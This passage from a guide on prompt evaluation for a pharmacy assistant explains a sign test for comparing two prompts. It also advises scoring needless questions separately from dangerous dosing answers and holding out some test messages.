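To compare two prompts, the developer can send both the same messages and count only those where one reply is acceptable and the other isn't. Suppose there are n such messages, and the prompt that wins less often wins b of them. If the prompts were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur with probability

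P = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, b)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of n. If the examples fix eight replies and spoil two, P is about 11%, which is weak evidence that they help. If they fix twelve and spoil two, P is about 1%. The prompts will often do equally well, so the developer may need a hundred or more messages to find fourteen on which they differ.

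An evaluation should count needless clarifying questions and dangerous answers separately, because a set of examples can reduce total errors and still make the prompt worse. For example, a set might prevent five needless questions but allow one wrong answer about a child's dose. A pharmacist should judge the replies, or at least check a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts.

Each time the developer changes an example to fix a failed test, that test becomes less informative, because the set now fits it. The developer should therefore keep some messages unused until the end. The developer should also repeat the comparison when the pharmacy moves to a new model, because the same two examples helped Gemini Flash Lite but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by more than a quarter.
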